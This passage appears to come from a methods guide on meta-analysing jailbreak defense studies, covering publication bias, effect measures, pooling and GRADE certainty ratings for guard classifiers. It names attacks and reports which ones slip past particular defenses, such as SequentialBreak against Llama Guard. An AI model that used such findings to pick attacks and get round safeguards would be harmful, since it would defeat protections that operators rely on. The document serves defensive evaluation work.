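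Even a perfect test of asymmetry would miss much of the publication bias in research on jailbreak defenses. Funnel plots work best when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished but large ones are published. That is plausible for clinical trials, because a trial with thousands of patients is hard to hide. But a team may test a defense on 520 requests overnight on its own computers, without anyone else knowing. If disappointing tests of every size are equally likely to go unpublished, the whole funnel shifts toward better results but stays symmetrical, so Egger's regression would not detect the bias.

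### Evidence from three other fields

Machine learning for fluid dynamics is the closest comparison, because researchers there also propose new methods and test them against baselines they chose themselves. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 82 articles that used machine learning to solve fluid-related equations and compared its speed, or the computation it needed, with that of a standard numerical method. In 76 of these articles (93%), the researchers claimed that machine learning did better, and in four they said it did worse.

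Of those 76 claims, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some researchers compared a fast but rough machine-learning solver with a slow, very accurate standard one, which could have run faster at the same lower accuracy. Others chose an inefficient standard method. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven. A weak attack can similarly inflate the results in a defense paper.

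McGreivy and Hakim also looked for a natural experiment, because a 93% success rate doesn't prove that failures are missing. They took 60 articles about a technique that researchers in the field know to be slower than standard methods. Only five (8%) compared speed in the abstract, and seven did so anywhere in the article. Of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage, 61 (80%) compared speed in the abstract. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the group of 76 included only articles that compared speed or cost, but that selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

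Reviewers could use this design for jailbreak defenses without having to find unpublished studies. Outside teams have measured over-refusal for many guard classifiers, so a reviewer could check whether the original papers on the classifiers with the highest over-refusal rates were less likely to report over-refusal.

In psychology, researchers can compare ordinary papers with Registered Reports, for which journals review the plan and decide whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, checked the first hypothesis in each paper. The results supported it in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. If ordinary research also had a 44% success rate, unpublished failures could explain the whole difference only if about 54 of every 56 failures went unpublished, which is probably too many. Researchers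 can also turn a failure into a success by trying several analyses, and they may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010), in *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies*, applied funnel methods to reviews of 16 stroke treatments, which together covered 1,359 animal experiments from 525 publications. Only ten publications (2%) reported no significant effect on the amount of brain damage. Egger's regression found asymmetry for all 16 treatments. The team also used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side of a funnel and adds mirror images of studies on the other side. This added 214 experiments and lowered the estimated average benefit from 31.3% to 23.8%.

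That correction is a rough estimate, and Sena and colleagues don't trust the method to correct the result for any single treatment. In their own data, trim-and-fill found nothing missing for NXY-059, the drug that later failed in patients, but another review had located four unpublished experiments on it, two of which showed no benefit.

### What is known about jailbreak defense papers

No published study appears to have directly measured reporting bias in jailbreak defense papers. Evidence from other fields makes such bias likely but can't show how large it is.

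The closest available measurements of missing results come from small samples. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot study in which only one of ten alignment papers met its standard for complete reporting. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares six papers on defenses against prompt injection and finds that three report a usable false-positive rate, two report none, and one reports figures that belong to its attack-testing setup.

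The direction of the bias isn't obvious either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, notes that successful new attacks are attractive to publish, while failed attacks may never appear. Defense developers want a low ASR, but attack developers want a high one and may test their attack on several well-known defenses, then report only the defenses it broke. A popular defense could therefore look too strong in its original paper and too weak in later attack papers. Reviewers shouldn't assume these biases cancel out. They should record whether each result comes from a defense paper, an attack paper or an independent benchmark, and compare the three groups.

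### Comparing preprints with conference papers

Mai and colleagues could not use funnel plots in their November 2026 review of systems that route work between models, because they had counted how many reports claimed an improvement and had not calculated effect sizes. Instead, they compared reports that named a journal or conference with preprints. Of the published reports, 78.8% claimed better quality, compared with 73.5% of the preprints (adjusted odds ratio 1.33, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.63). The odds ratios for claimed savings in computation and delay were 0.97 and 0.99, so publication seemed to make no difference to those claims.

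This pattern is consistent with conferences and journals preferring papers with better-quality results. But good teams may also write papers that are both more successful and more likely to be accepted, and some of the preprints were probably still awaiting a decision. The comparison also misses studies that were never posted, because it includes only public papers. It is still worth copying because it takes little work and doesn't depend on how many requests each paper used. A jailbreak review could improve on it by comparing how much each defense reduced ASR, not just whether the paper claimed a reduction.

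### Rejected submissions on OpenReview

OpenReview is a website where many machine-learning conferences run their peer review. The ICLR conference publishes all its submissions and their reviews there, including those for rejected papers (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*). NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only if the authors agree, and ICML kept its reviews closed until 2025. ICLR received nearly 20,000 submissions for 2026 (Lee, 2026, *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*).

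A review team could collect every defense paper submitted to ICLR in one year and compare the results in accepted and rejected papers. *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) shows that comparisons on this scale are feasible. It analyzes 5,453 accepted and 14,974 rejected papers, some of them from OpenReview, and finds higher acceptance rates for papers with a strongly negative stance. That study measured attitudes toward earlier work, so it doesn't show that conferences readily accept papers about failed experiments. The team would have to match rejected papers to later versions accepted elsewhere to avoid counting some studies twice.

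If a peer reviewer asked for a test against a stronger attack and the result appears in a public reply, the review team can check whether the final paper includes it.

Rejected ICLR papers are an incomplete record of unsuccessful submissions. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, about 30% of respondents said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences, often because they fear that a public rejection will count against the paper at the next one. More importantly, many failures never reach a conference at all. Sena and colleagues cite a study of abstracts from a medical conference in which researchers had never submitted a manuscript for 76% of the unpublished projects. Lee cites a finding that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results from one group of US-funded experiments. If accepted and rejected defense papers had similar results, that would suggest conferences aren't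 filtering out failures, but authors might still be withholding them.

Some failures do appear in workshops. *Position* (2024), an argument for publishing negative results in machine learning, mentions the NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", which collects unexpected negative results. Reviewers should search its papers too.

### Outcomes that disappear between versions

Medical reviewers find unreported outcomes by comparing a trial's paper with its registered plan. Defense papers rarely have such a plan, because AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, *Reproducibility*, 2025). Page and colleagues suggest comparing the methods section with the results when there is no plan. Reviewers of defense papers can also compare the first and last arXiv versions and check the code repository for tests the paper doesn't mention.

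The first version of a paper might include a test on multi-turn conversations that is missing from the conference version. The authors may have dropped it because the defense did badly, or only because they ran out of pages. Reviewers can usually tell which by reading the earlier result. A script with no published output is harder to interpret, because the authors may never have run it. The team should ask them and record the answer.

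A paper's first version is a poor substitute for a registered plan, because its authors wrote it after seeing their results. If they had already left out a test with unfavorable results, comparing versions won't reveal the omission.

### Missing over-refusal figures

A missing over-refusal rate is easy to spot, and the review team can calculate how much the missing figures could matter. Suppose 12 of 20 studies report an average over-refusal rate of 3%, and the other eight don't report the rate. If those eight also average 3%, the overall average is 3%. If they average 15%, the overall average is 7.8%. An operator who could accept 3% but not 7.8% shouldn't rely on the published average.

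Mai and colleagues did a similar calculation for reports on two ways of choosing between models or parts of models. Among reports that gave a result for computation, 53% of those on "hard" selection claimed savings, compared with 43% of those on "soft" selection. Many more of the soft-selection reports left the result out. When Mai and colleagues counted every missing result as a failure to save computation, the figures fell to 43% and 22%, roughly doubling the gap between the methods. That assumption is deliberately harsh, since some researchers never measured computation. But if a ranking of defenses changes under such an assumption, it depends heavily on the missing data.

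### Company tests that outsiders never see

Companies that run chatbots test their defenses internally, and outsiders don't know how many of those tests the companies publish. Anthropic's reports on its Constitutional Classifiers are detailed, but a reader can't tell from them whether the company also tried other defenses that failed. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against treating companies' safety reports as an unbiased census, and adds that a company with more documentation may just have more capacity to write it.

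A company can have a good reason to withhold its attack prompts. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues argue against publishing working attack material because it could help attackers and let developers tune their models to the test. They would give authorized reviewers controlled access instead. In ROB-ME's terms, this reason for withholding prompts is unrelated to the result. But it rarely justifies withholding the ASR, the number of attempts or the over-refusal rate, since these figures don't reveal the prompts.

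A review team should write to each company whose defense it covers, ask for a list of completed tests and their headline results, and publish the answers, including refusals to answer. If a company confirms that it ran a test but won't give the result, the team can enter that missing result in its ROB-ME record.

Reviewers can avoid much of this checking by running new tests under registered selection rules and publishing every result. Page and colleagues note that missing studies are not a concern when a review includes only studies identified before anyone knew their results. The review would still miss failed defenses that nobody published, but it would have complete results for the defenses the team tested.

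## Combining results across studies

Medical reviewers who want one answer from many studies usually calculate a weighted average. A team reviewing jailbreak defenses can do the same in minutes, but it first has to choose what to average and check that the studies measured similar enough things.

### Three ways to measure an effect

Suppose one defense cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 9%, and another cuts it from 10% to 1%. Reviewers could express each effect as a relative reduction, a log odds ratio or a risk difference (the ASR without the defense minus the ASR with it).

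| Measure | 90% to 9% | 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 81 points | 9 points |
| Relative reduction | 90% | 90% |
| Log odds ratio | 4.5 | 2.4 |

Suppose one defense lowers a system's attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 9%, and another lowers a different system's ASR from 10% to 1%. Both reduce ASR by 90%, but out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first defense stops 810 that would have succeeded, while the second stops only 90. An operator would still prefer to run the second system, because it complies with 10 of the 1,000 requests instead of 90. Readers can't work out either fact from the relative reduction alone, so a review should always give the ASR both with and without the defense.

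The risk difference depends heavily on the starting rate, since no defense can remove more than 10 percentage points from an ASR of 10%. The relative reduction becomes unstable when the starting rate is low. If only four of 200 requests succeed without a defense, each of those requests the defense blocks adds 25 percentage points to the relative reduction.

The log odds ratio fails when an ASR is 0% or 100%, which happens often in jailbreak research. In the CASCADE experiments by Luo and Han, the classifier Prompt Guard cut the success rate of the LLM-Adaptive attack on Vicuna-7B from 100% to zero, which makes the odds ratio infinite. Statisticians usually fix this by adding half a success and half a failure to each condition. This gives a log odds ratio of 10.6 for CASCADE's 100 requests, but the same perfect result on 520 requests would give 13.9, although the defense would be no better.

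The risk ratio is the attack success rate (ASR) with the defense divided by the ASR without it, and its logarithm is a reasonable measure to average. Reviewers can easily convert the average back to a relative reduction, since a risk ratio of 0.4 is a reduction of 60%. The logarithm is undefined if the ASR with the defense is zero, but it can be used when the ASR without the defense is 100%.

### The random-effects model

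The simplest kind of meta-analysis assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. That is implausible for jailbreak defenses, so a random-effects model is a better starting point. It assumes that the true effects vary around an average:

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

Here y_i is the result of study i, μ is the average true effect, u_i is the gap between that study's true effect and the average, and e_i is chance error. The chance error has variance v_i, which is smaller in larger studies. The gaps have variance τ² (tau squared), which the reviewer estimates from how much the results differ. The combined estimate is a weighted average:

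$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \hat{\tau}^2}$$

Two teams have tested Llama Guard against ReNeLLM, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request and places it inside another task. Each team used two target models:

| Team | Target model | ASR without defense | ASR with Llama Guard | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 91% | 37% | 59% |
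| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| Luo and Han | Vicuna-7B | 91% | 39% | 57% |
| Luo and Han | GPT-3.5 | 95% | 41% | 57% |

Luo and Han used 100 requests. The percentages from Xu and colleagues are consistent with a set of 200 requests. If we treat the four results as independent, the model gives an average relative reduction of 51%, with a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 64%.

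Reviewers usually report heterogeneity, the variation between studies beyond what chance explains, as I²:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q}$$

Q is the sum of the squared distances of the k results from their average, each divided by the variance expected from chance for that result. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would be about k − 1. Reviewers calculate I² as (Q − (k − 1))/Q and set it to zero if the result is negative. Here Q is 25.1 and I² is 88%, so chance probably explains only a small part of the disagreement.

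I² depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much their effects differ, though people often read it as a measure of the differences alone. If the same four pairs of percentages had come from a tenth as many requests, I² would be zero, because chance alone could have explained the differences.

The prediction interval is more useful to an operator. It estimates the range in which the true effect would fall in a new setting, such as another model:

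$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + SE^2}$$

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of results shrinks, reaching 4.3 with four results. The 95% prediction interval runs from an 88% reduction to a doubling of the ASR. A filter that can only block messages is very unlikely to double the ASR. The upper end is that high mainly because four results are too few to predict a fifth precisely.

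A reviewer shouldn't drop the Llama-3-8B result just because the other three agree closely, at 57% to 59%. That would be removing a result for being inconvenient, and the agreement may be partly luck. Luo and Han used Llama Guard 3 to check the chatbot's answers, while Xu and colleagues classify Llama Guard as an input filter. The two teams also used different requests. Each team used the same requests for both of its results, so the four results are not fully independent. The calculation is a fair illustration of the method, but a review shouldn't publish the 51% as the effect of Llama Guard.

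### Three studies of Llama 2

Barcha Correia and colleagues give an example of three studies that look easy to combine. All three tested defenses on Llama-2-7B-chat using the PAIR attack and requests from AdvBench, and all reported ASR. The defenses were SmoothLLM, which randomly alters copies of the prompt; latent adversarial training, which trains the model while disturbing its internal representations; and Course-Correction, which trains the model to turn back after it has started a harmful answer.

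Even the undefended ASRs differ between the three studies, because the researchers used different requests, model variants and settings. A random-effects model would allow for this variation, but the reviewer still wouldn't know which differences mattered.

The choice of effect size can hide or exaggerate such gaps. For example, GCG's success rate against undefended Llama 2 was 51% in the SmoothLLM paper and 71% in another. SmoothLLM cut the 51% rate to 0.1%, a risk difference of 50.9 points and a relative reduction of 99.8%. A defense that cut 71% to 0.1% would have a risk difference 20 points larger and almost the same relative reduction. Calling that defense 20 points better would be misleading, because both leave the same ASR.

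Pooling the three PAIR studies isn't defensible, because they have different starting rates and test different defenses. One defense changes the prompt, while the other two change the model. Averaging their results wouldn't give the effect of any defense that someone could actually install.

Three studies of SmoothLLM alone would be better suited to pooling. The team would still need to check that the attackers had similar numbers of attempts and that the judges defined success similarly. If the researchers published results for each request, the team could also restrict the comparison to requests that all three studies used.

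### Reviewing without an average

Reviewers who decide against pooling still have to explain how they reached their conclusions. Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM), a 2020 reporting guideline for such reviews, asks them to state how they grouped the studies, which measure they used to compare results, how they summarized those results, and why they gave some more prominence than others. Without this guidance, a review that doesn't pool can easily turn back into an expert's impression of the literature.

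A SWiM-style summary of the three PAIR studies could be a table with one row per defense, showing both ASRs, the number of requests and attempts, and the judge. For a defense with many results, reviewers can give the median and the range. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, Llama Guard's median relative reduction over 13 attacks was 87% on Mistral-7B (range 21% to 99%) and 67% on Llama-3-8B (range 0% to 100%).

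Counting how many results favor a defense is a much worse method. Xu and colleagues tested five defenses in their benchmark, Security Cube. They ran 13 attacks against each defense on two models, which makes 26 comparisons per defense. The averages below are unweighted.

| Defense | Comparisons in which ASR fell | Average reduction, Mistral-7B | Average reduction, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | 26 of 26 | 88% | 92% |
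| CircuitBreaker | 26 of 26 | 71% | 77% |
| Aligner | 25 of 26 | 45% | 39% |
| Llama Guard | 24 of 26 | 69% | 58% |
| SelfReminder | 24 of 26 | 31% | 91% |

By this count, Aligner, which uses a second model to rewrite the chatbot's answers, beats both Llama Guard and SelfReminder. Yet Aligner's average reduction over all 26 comparisons is only 42%, the lowest of the five. Counting treats SelfReminder's 1.3% reduction against one attack the same as its 100% reduction against another.

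Counting statistically significant results is an unreliable way to combine studies, because a small study can miss a large effect. Counting the papers that report success is even less reliable, since nearly every paper that proposes a defense reports that it works.

The averages also need some care because a defense's performance can vary widely between attacks. Hidden State Guard, which detects jailbreaks from a language model's internal representations of the prompt, cut the attack success rate by at least 96% for 11 of the 13 attacks. It did much worse against ActorBreaker, which uses a multi-turn conversation, and MultiJail, which uses languages other than English. Against MultiJail on Mistral-7B, it cut the success rate by only 20%, compared with 87% for Llama Guard. An operator whose users speak many languages might reasonably prefer Llama Guard. Hidden State Guard also added more delay,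 about 3.2 seconds compared with 0.8 for Llama Guard, but needed less than half as much memory.

### Network meta-analysis

Few papers compare the two defenses that a particular operator is choosing between. Network meta-analysis can compare them indirectly if separate studies have tested each one against the same alternative. If one study compares defense A with no defense and another does so for defense B, the indirect estimate is:

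$$\ln RR_{AB} = \ln RR_{A0} - \ln RR_{B0}$$

RR is the risk ratio, and 0 stands for no defense. A full network combines many such indirect comparisons with any direct ones, and reviewers can check whether the direct and indirect estimates agree.

The method depends on transitivity, the assumption that the studies are similar in everything that could change the defenses' relative effects. In medicine, this assumption might fail if one drug was tested mostly on young patients and the other mostly on old ones.

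The results from Xu and colleagues show how badly an indirect comparison can fail for jailbreak defenses. Suppose one paper had tested only SelfReminder on Llama-3-8B, and another only Llama Guard on Mistral-7B. Against ReNeLLM, SelfReminder left 21% of the original successes and Llama Guard left 41%. The indirect risk ratio would be 0.21/0.41, or about 0.52, so SelfReminder would seem to let through about half as many attacks as Llama Guard.

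Xu and colleagues tested both defenses on both models, so their results provide a check on that network estimate. On Llama-3-8B the direct ratio was 0.29, so SelfReminder did even better than estimated. On Mistral-7B the ratio was 1.54, so SelfReminder let through about 50% more attacks than Llama Guard. An operator who relied on the network estimate to protect Mistral-7B would therefore have chosen the wrong defense.

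Results are hard to combine partly because "no defense" means something different for each model. An undefended Llama-3-8B already has safety training that SelfReminder can reinforce. Xu and colleagues suggest that SelfReminder does poorly on Mistral-7B because that model's safety training is weaker.

Adaptive tests also make the assumption harder to meet, because two defenses should face different prompts. Reviewers could still compare the defenses in a network if the testers had equal skill, time and access, but papers rarely report enough detail to confirm this.

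### Running the defenses again

A team can avoid many of these problems by testing all the defenses itself. Luo and Han did this in CASCADE, which they describe as a study of 19 attacks and 15 defenses. They covered only attacks that fit in a single prompt and need no access to the target's internals.

They first ran the 19 attacks on six undefended models. They sorted the attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of queries per request, from five in some groups to 80 in another. If an attack had several variants, the variants shared its queries. They then chose five effective attacks for the main test.

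Separately, they measured how much each of the 15 defenses worsened a model's answers to ordinary requests, and excluded the four with the largest losses, including SmoothLLM, from the attack test. The main comparison therefore covers 11 defenses and five attacks on two older models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. The experiment is still large, but smaller than its headline numbers.

The table gives some of the results for single defenses. The reduction is an average over the five attacks and both models, and the change in answer quality comes from three other models.

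| Defense | Position | Average relative reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Input | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| WildGuard | Output | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Output | 67.2% | −8.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Output | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Input | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Input | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| SelfReminder | System prompt | 18.1% | −6.7% |

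Luo and Han conclude that no single defense is best, and the results for individual attacks support this. On Vicuna-7B, the perplexity filter cut the success rate of the DSN attack, which appends machine-generated text, from 93% to 1%, but left LLM-Adaptive at 100%. Prompt Guard stopped LLM-Adaptive completely but left DSN at 60%. Llama Guard's average reduction was 67%, but its reduction was only 3% against SequentialBreak, which hides the request among other material. An attacker who knows this will use SequentialBreak, so the average is a poor guide to what they could achieve.

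Combining defenses worked much better. Running Prompt Guard and the guard classifier gpt-oss-safeguard on the input, and Llama Guard and WildGuard on the output, reduced the attack success rate by 94.6% on average. Adding SelfReminder and GuardReasoner raised this reduction to 97.4%, and no attack succeeded on more than 7% of requests. However, the guard models in that system had 43 billion parameters in total and added about two seconds to each answer.

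ReNeLLM attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded 39% of the time with Llama Guard alone, 38% with WildGuard alone, and 11% when Luo and Han ran the two together. Reviewers couldn't have worked out the combined rate from separate papers, because it depends on how many requests both guards miss. It would have been 0% if they missed entirely different requests and about 38% if they missed the same ones.

They also tested three combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 requests from HarmBench. Average reductions in attack success ranged from 84.8% to 100%, which suggests that the benefits carry over to other models. But without a defense, three of the five attacks succeeded on GPT-5.4-mini only 2%, 5% and 7.5% of the time, while the other two succeeded 52% and 74% of the time. The average weights all five attacks equally, so a fifth of a defense's score can come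 from stopping four requests out of 200.

The two larger combinations also rejected about 8% of 250 harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, while the smallest rejected 1.2%. Without a defense, neither model rejected any.

CASCADE shows how much the number of attempts matters in real data. On GPT-3.5, one combination of refusal examples and safety reminders in the prompt reduced LLM-Adaptive's average success on a single try from 92.7% to 2.9%, a relative reduction of 97%. When attackers had 15 tries per request, the ASR fell from 100% to 22%, a smaller relative reduction of 78%.

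Testing every defense under the same conditions has its own weaknesses. Luo and Han had to set up other people's methods themselves, and some of their settings differed from the originals. They gave one defense ten examples of refusals, while its inventors had used one or two. They also chose attacks based on success against undefended models, so an attack designed to beat a particular guard might have been left out. They acknowledge this and explain that choosing attacks to suit each defense could look like cherry-picking.

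The check on the judge in one study was better than most. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with their own and found that it was right on 82% of outputs from undefended models and 90% of outputs from defended ones. Reviewers can therefore see that its accuracy differs between the two conditions, though its mix of errors may differ too.

### Whether the rankings agree

CASCADE and Security Cube share only two defenses in their main attack tests, so nobody can compare their full rankings. These are the average relative reductions for those two:

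| Defense | Security Cube, Mistral-7B | Security Cube, Llama-3-8B | CASCADE, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 67% |
| SelfReminder | 31% | 91% | 18% |

Llama Guard wins in CASCADE. In Security Cube, it wins on Mistral-7B but loses clearly on Llama-3-8B. The two studies don't exactly contradict each other, because the biggest disagreement is between the two models within Security Cube. SelfReminder ranks last of the five defenses on Mistral-7B but second on Llama-3-8B, just behind Hidden State Guard.

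The different sets of attacks don't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Both studies used ReNeLLM, and in Security Cube, SelfReminder reduced its success rate by 37% on Mistral-7B and 79% on Llama-3-8B. In CASCADE, SelfReminder made almost no difference on either model. The models probably explain some of this difference, since safety reminders may help only if a model has learned to act on them. Luo and Han also allowed 80 queries per request, and the two teams may have set up the attack differently.

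Llama Guard's averages are closer together, ranging from 58% to 69%, even though the teams used different versions of it in different positions. A plausible explanation is that a separate guard depends less on the chatbot's own safety training, but with only two studies, this is still a hypothesis to test.

Two studies do agree on a more specific finding, that WildGuard's input version stops more attacks than its output version but has worse side effects. CASCADE found that the input version reduced ASR more but did more damage to answer quality. Wang and colleagues, who tested both versions on Llama-3-8B with a different set of attacks, found that it let through slightly fewer harmful answers but wrongly flagged more harmless prompts. The agreement is more convincing because the studies measured side effects in different ways. An operator can probably rely on the direction of this trade-off,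 but not on its exact size.

A review could treat each large experiment as one study and compare defenses within it before combining results across experiments. This keeps the requests, judge and attempts the same for the defenses being compared. Reviewers would need several such experiments with more defenses in common, and they should expect separate answers for models with weak and strong safety training.

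### Testing whole systems

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, by Maple and colleagues, measures how well complete systems resist attack. It covers eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The team gave each model 264 harmful requests in plain form and again after applying known single-prompt attacks. The results cover 11 attacks because the team excluded a twelfth after finding a problem with the judge.

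The benchmark's main measure, the resilience gap, is a risk difference, calculated as the share of unsafe answers under attack minus the share without an attack. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. For the three smaller models, the average gap was about 21 points.

Three of the five larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The models may have recognized the attacks and refused, they may have failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. Maple and colleagues can't tell which from their data, so it would be premature to call these models unusually robust.

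The choice of requests also affects the gap. The team looked for requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely but most had handled safely. This gives the attacks some safe behavior to break, but the 11.1% therefore doesn't describe harmful requests in general. Some of the starting rates rest on very little data. For violent crimes, the 1.56% starting rate corresponds to only three unsafe answers if each of the eight models answered 24 requests once.

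An operator choosing between these eight models could use the benchmark as a rough guide, allowing for its judge's high error rates. The benchmark can't rank defenses, because the team never tested the same model with and without a particular defense. A low rate of unsafe answers could come from any part of a model's training. The benchmark's results therefore neither support nor contradict the rankings in CASCADE and Security Cube. Running the same requests and attacks on one of these models with and without Llama Guard would allow a comparison with those rankings.

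### Reproducing published rates

Inconsistent definitions of success are only one reason Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some published ASRs. They also point out that some of the attacks are several years old and the original targets may have been easier to break. An attack tuned to one family of models may also work poorly on others. These are all differences in test design, so correcting the arithmetic of a meta-analysis wouldn't remove them.

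CASCADE and Security Cube provide another check, because both teams ran seven of the same attacks on GPT-3.5 without a defense:

| Attack | Security Cube | CASCADE, one run | CASCADE, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 95.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| MultiJail | 68.5% | 61.8% | 95% |
| PAP | 62.5% | 45.5% | 59% |
| ReNeLLM | 83.0% | 63.3% | 95% |
| CodeAttack | 49.5% | 71.0% | 100% |
| GPTFuzzer | 92.5% | 69.0% | 69% |
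| FlipAttack | 62.0% | 91.5% | 100% |

A "run" in CASCADE tries each variant of an attack once, so it can include several queries. The two teams' results for LLM-Adaptive are close. For FlipAttack, they differ by about 30 points for one run and 38 for all attempts. Extra attempts explain some of the differences, but not GPTFuzzer's result, which was worse in CASCADE even with 80 queries. Luo and Han generated GPTFuzzer's prompts with a different language model from the original, which may be part of the reason. The teams also used different harmful requests.

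Neither team necessarily made a mistake. To check a published rate, a reviewer should start with the original requests, model version, judge and number of attempts, then change one at a time. If the rate holds until the reviewer changes the judge, for example, the reviewer can have people label the responses on which the two judges disagree.

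## Rating certainty and keeping the review current

In CASCADE, Llama Guard cut attack success by 67% on average. An operator who wants to install it on a different chatbot needs to know how far to trust that figure. Medical reviewers handle this kind of question with GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence on each outcome. For jailbreak defenses, such a rating can go out of date within months.

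### How GRADE ratings work

GRADE has four levels, each with standard wording.

| Level | Meaning | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | The guard reduces harmful answers |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could differ substantially | The guard probably reduces harmful answers |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially | The guard may reduce harmful answers |
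| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially | The guard's effect is very uncertain |

The meanings come from a clinical review, *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, and the wording is adapted from *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, define certainty a little differently, as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Their definition suits an operator better, because the operator mostly needs to know whether a guard does enough to justify using it.

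Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low, because treated and untreated patients may differ in unmeasured ways. A controlled test of a guard can reasonably start at high without randomization, since the same model answers the same requests with and without the guard. A test with no unguarded condition resembles a trial in which everyone gets the drug. Evidence from such trials starts at low and almost always drops to very low, according to *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

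Reviewers then lower the rating by one level, or sometimes two, for each type of serious problem they find: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision or reporting bias (which GRADE calls publication bias).

Reviewers usually lower the certainty rating for risk of bias if most of the evidence comes from high-risk studies. If low-risk studies also supply a substantial amount, reviewers compare the results of the two groups. They can keep every study without lowering the rating if the results are similar, but should use only the low-risk studies if there is an important difference. In a review about determined attackers, a few good adaptive tests could therefore replace many static ones.

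Inconsistency means that results differ by more than chance can explain and reviewers can't find a convincing reason. A set of small, industry-funded studies should raise suspicion of reporting bias.

Whether reviewers lower a rating for imprecision depends on their threshold for the smallest worthwhile benefit. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers would lower the rating if the threshold were 10 deaths prevented per 1,000, because the interval includes smaller benefits, but not if it were 5. A team reviewing guards should therefore set its threshold in the protocol, before it knows which choice gives the better rating.

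Indirectness is a mismatch between the review's question and the studies available to answer it. Reviewers can easily lower the certainty rating twice for the same mismatch. Guyatt and colleagues warn in *Core GRADE 4* that some risk-of-bias tools include items that GRADE counts as indirectness. The seven-domain instrument for defense studies has this problem, because reviewers using it can rate a static test at high risk of bias when the question is about adaptive attackers. They shouldn't then lower the certainty rating again because the attackers didn't adapt.

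### A summary table for guard classifiers

According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, reviewers should rate every outcome important to the decision, including undesirable ones. They also convert relative effects into absolute ones by applying them to an assumed starting rate. The first row below assumes that 100 of every 1,000 harmful requests succeed without a guard.

| Outcome | Result with a guard | Certainty | Reasons for lowering it |
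|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, attacks not tailored to the guard | 20 to 46 per 1,000 harmful requests, instead of 100 | Low | Inconsistency: one guard's reduction ranged from 0% to 100% between attacks. Indirectness: mostly models from 2023 and 2024 |
| Harmful answers, attackers who know the guard | No usable estimate | Very low | Starts at low. Risk of bias: paid testers did not attack the same system unguarded |
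| Everyday requests wrongly blocked | About 0.4 to 4 per 1,000 | Low | Indirectness: one company's guards. Reporting bias: the company chose what to publish |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests wrongly blocked | About 12 to more than 100 per 1,000 | Moderate | Inconsistency: the rate varies widely between guards |

These ratings are based on a handful of studies, and the full search in the protocol could change them. The first row uses CASCADE's average reductions for single guards, which ranged from 54% to 80%. Llama Guard's averages in Security Cube also fall in that range. A stricter reviewer might lower this row's rating again because CASCADE's judge made a fair number of mistakes, but they seem too few to explain reductions this large.

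The third row draws on Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers and leaves out the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Some of those figures lack an unguarded comparison, but this matters much less for wrongly blocked requests, because a guard can't block any until an operator installs it. Guyatt and colleagues make the same exception for surgical complications, which only people who have surgery can suffer. In a study of more than 97,000 outpatients who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Hardly anyone gets one spontaneously, so the study didn't need a control group.

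In GRADE's wording, guard classifiers *may* reduce harmful answers to untailored attacks, and they *probably* block some harmless requests that look suspicious. Their effect against attackers who know the guard is *very uncertain*.

### No successes in 100 attempts

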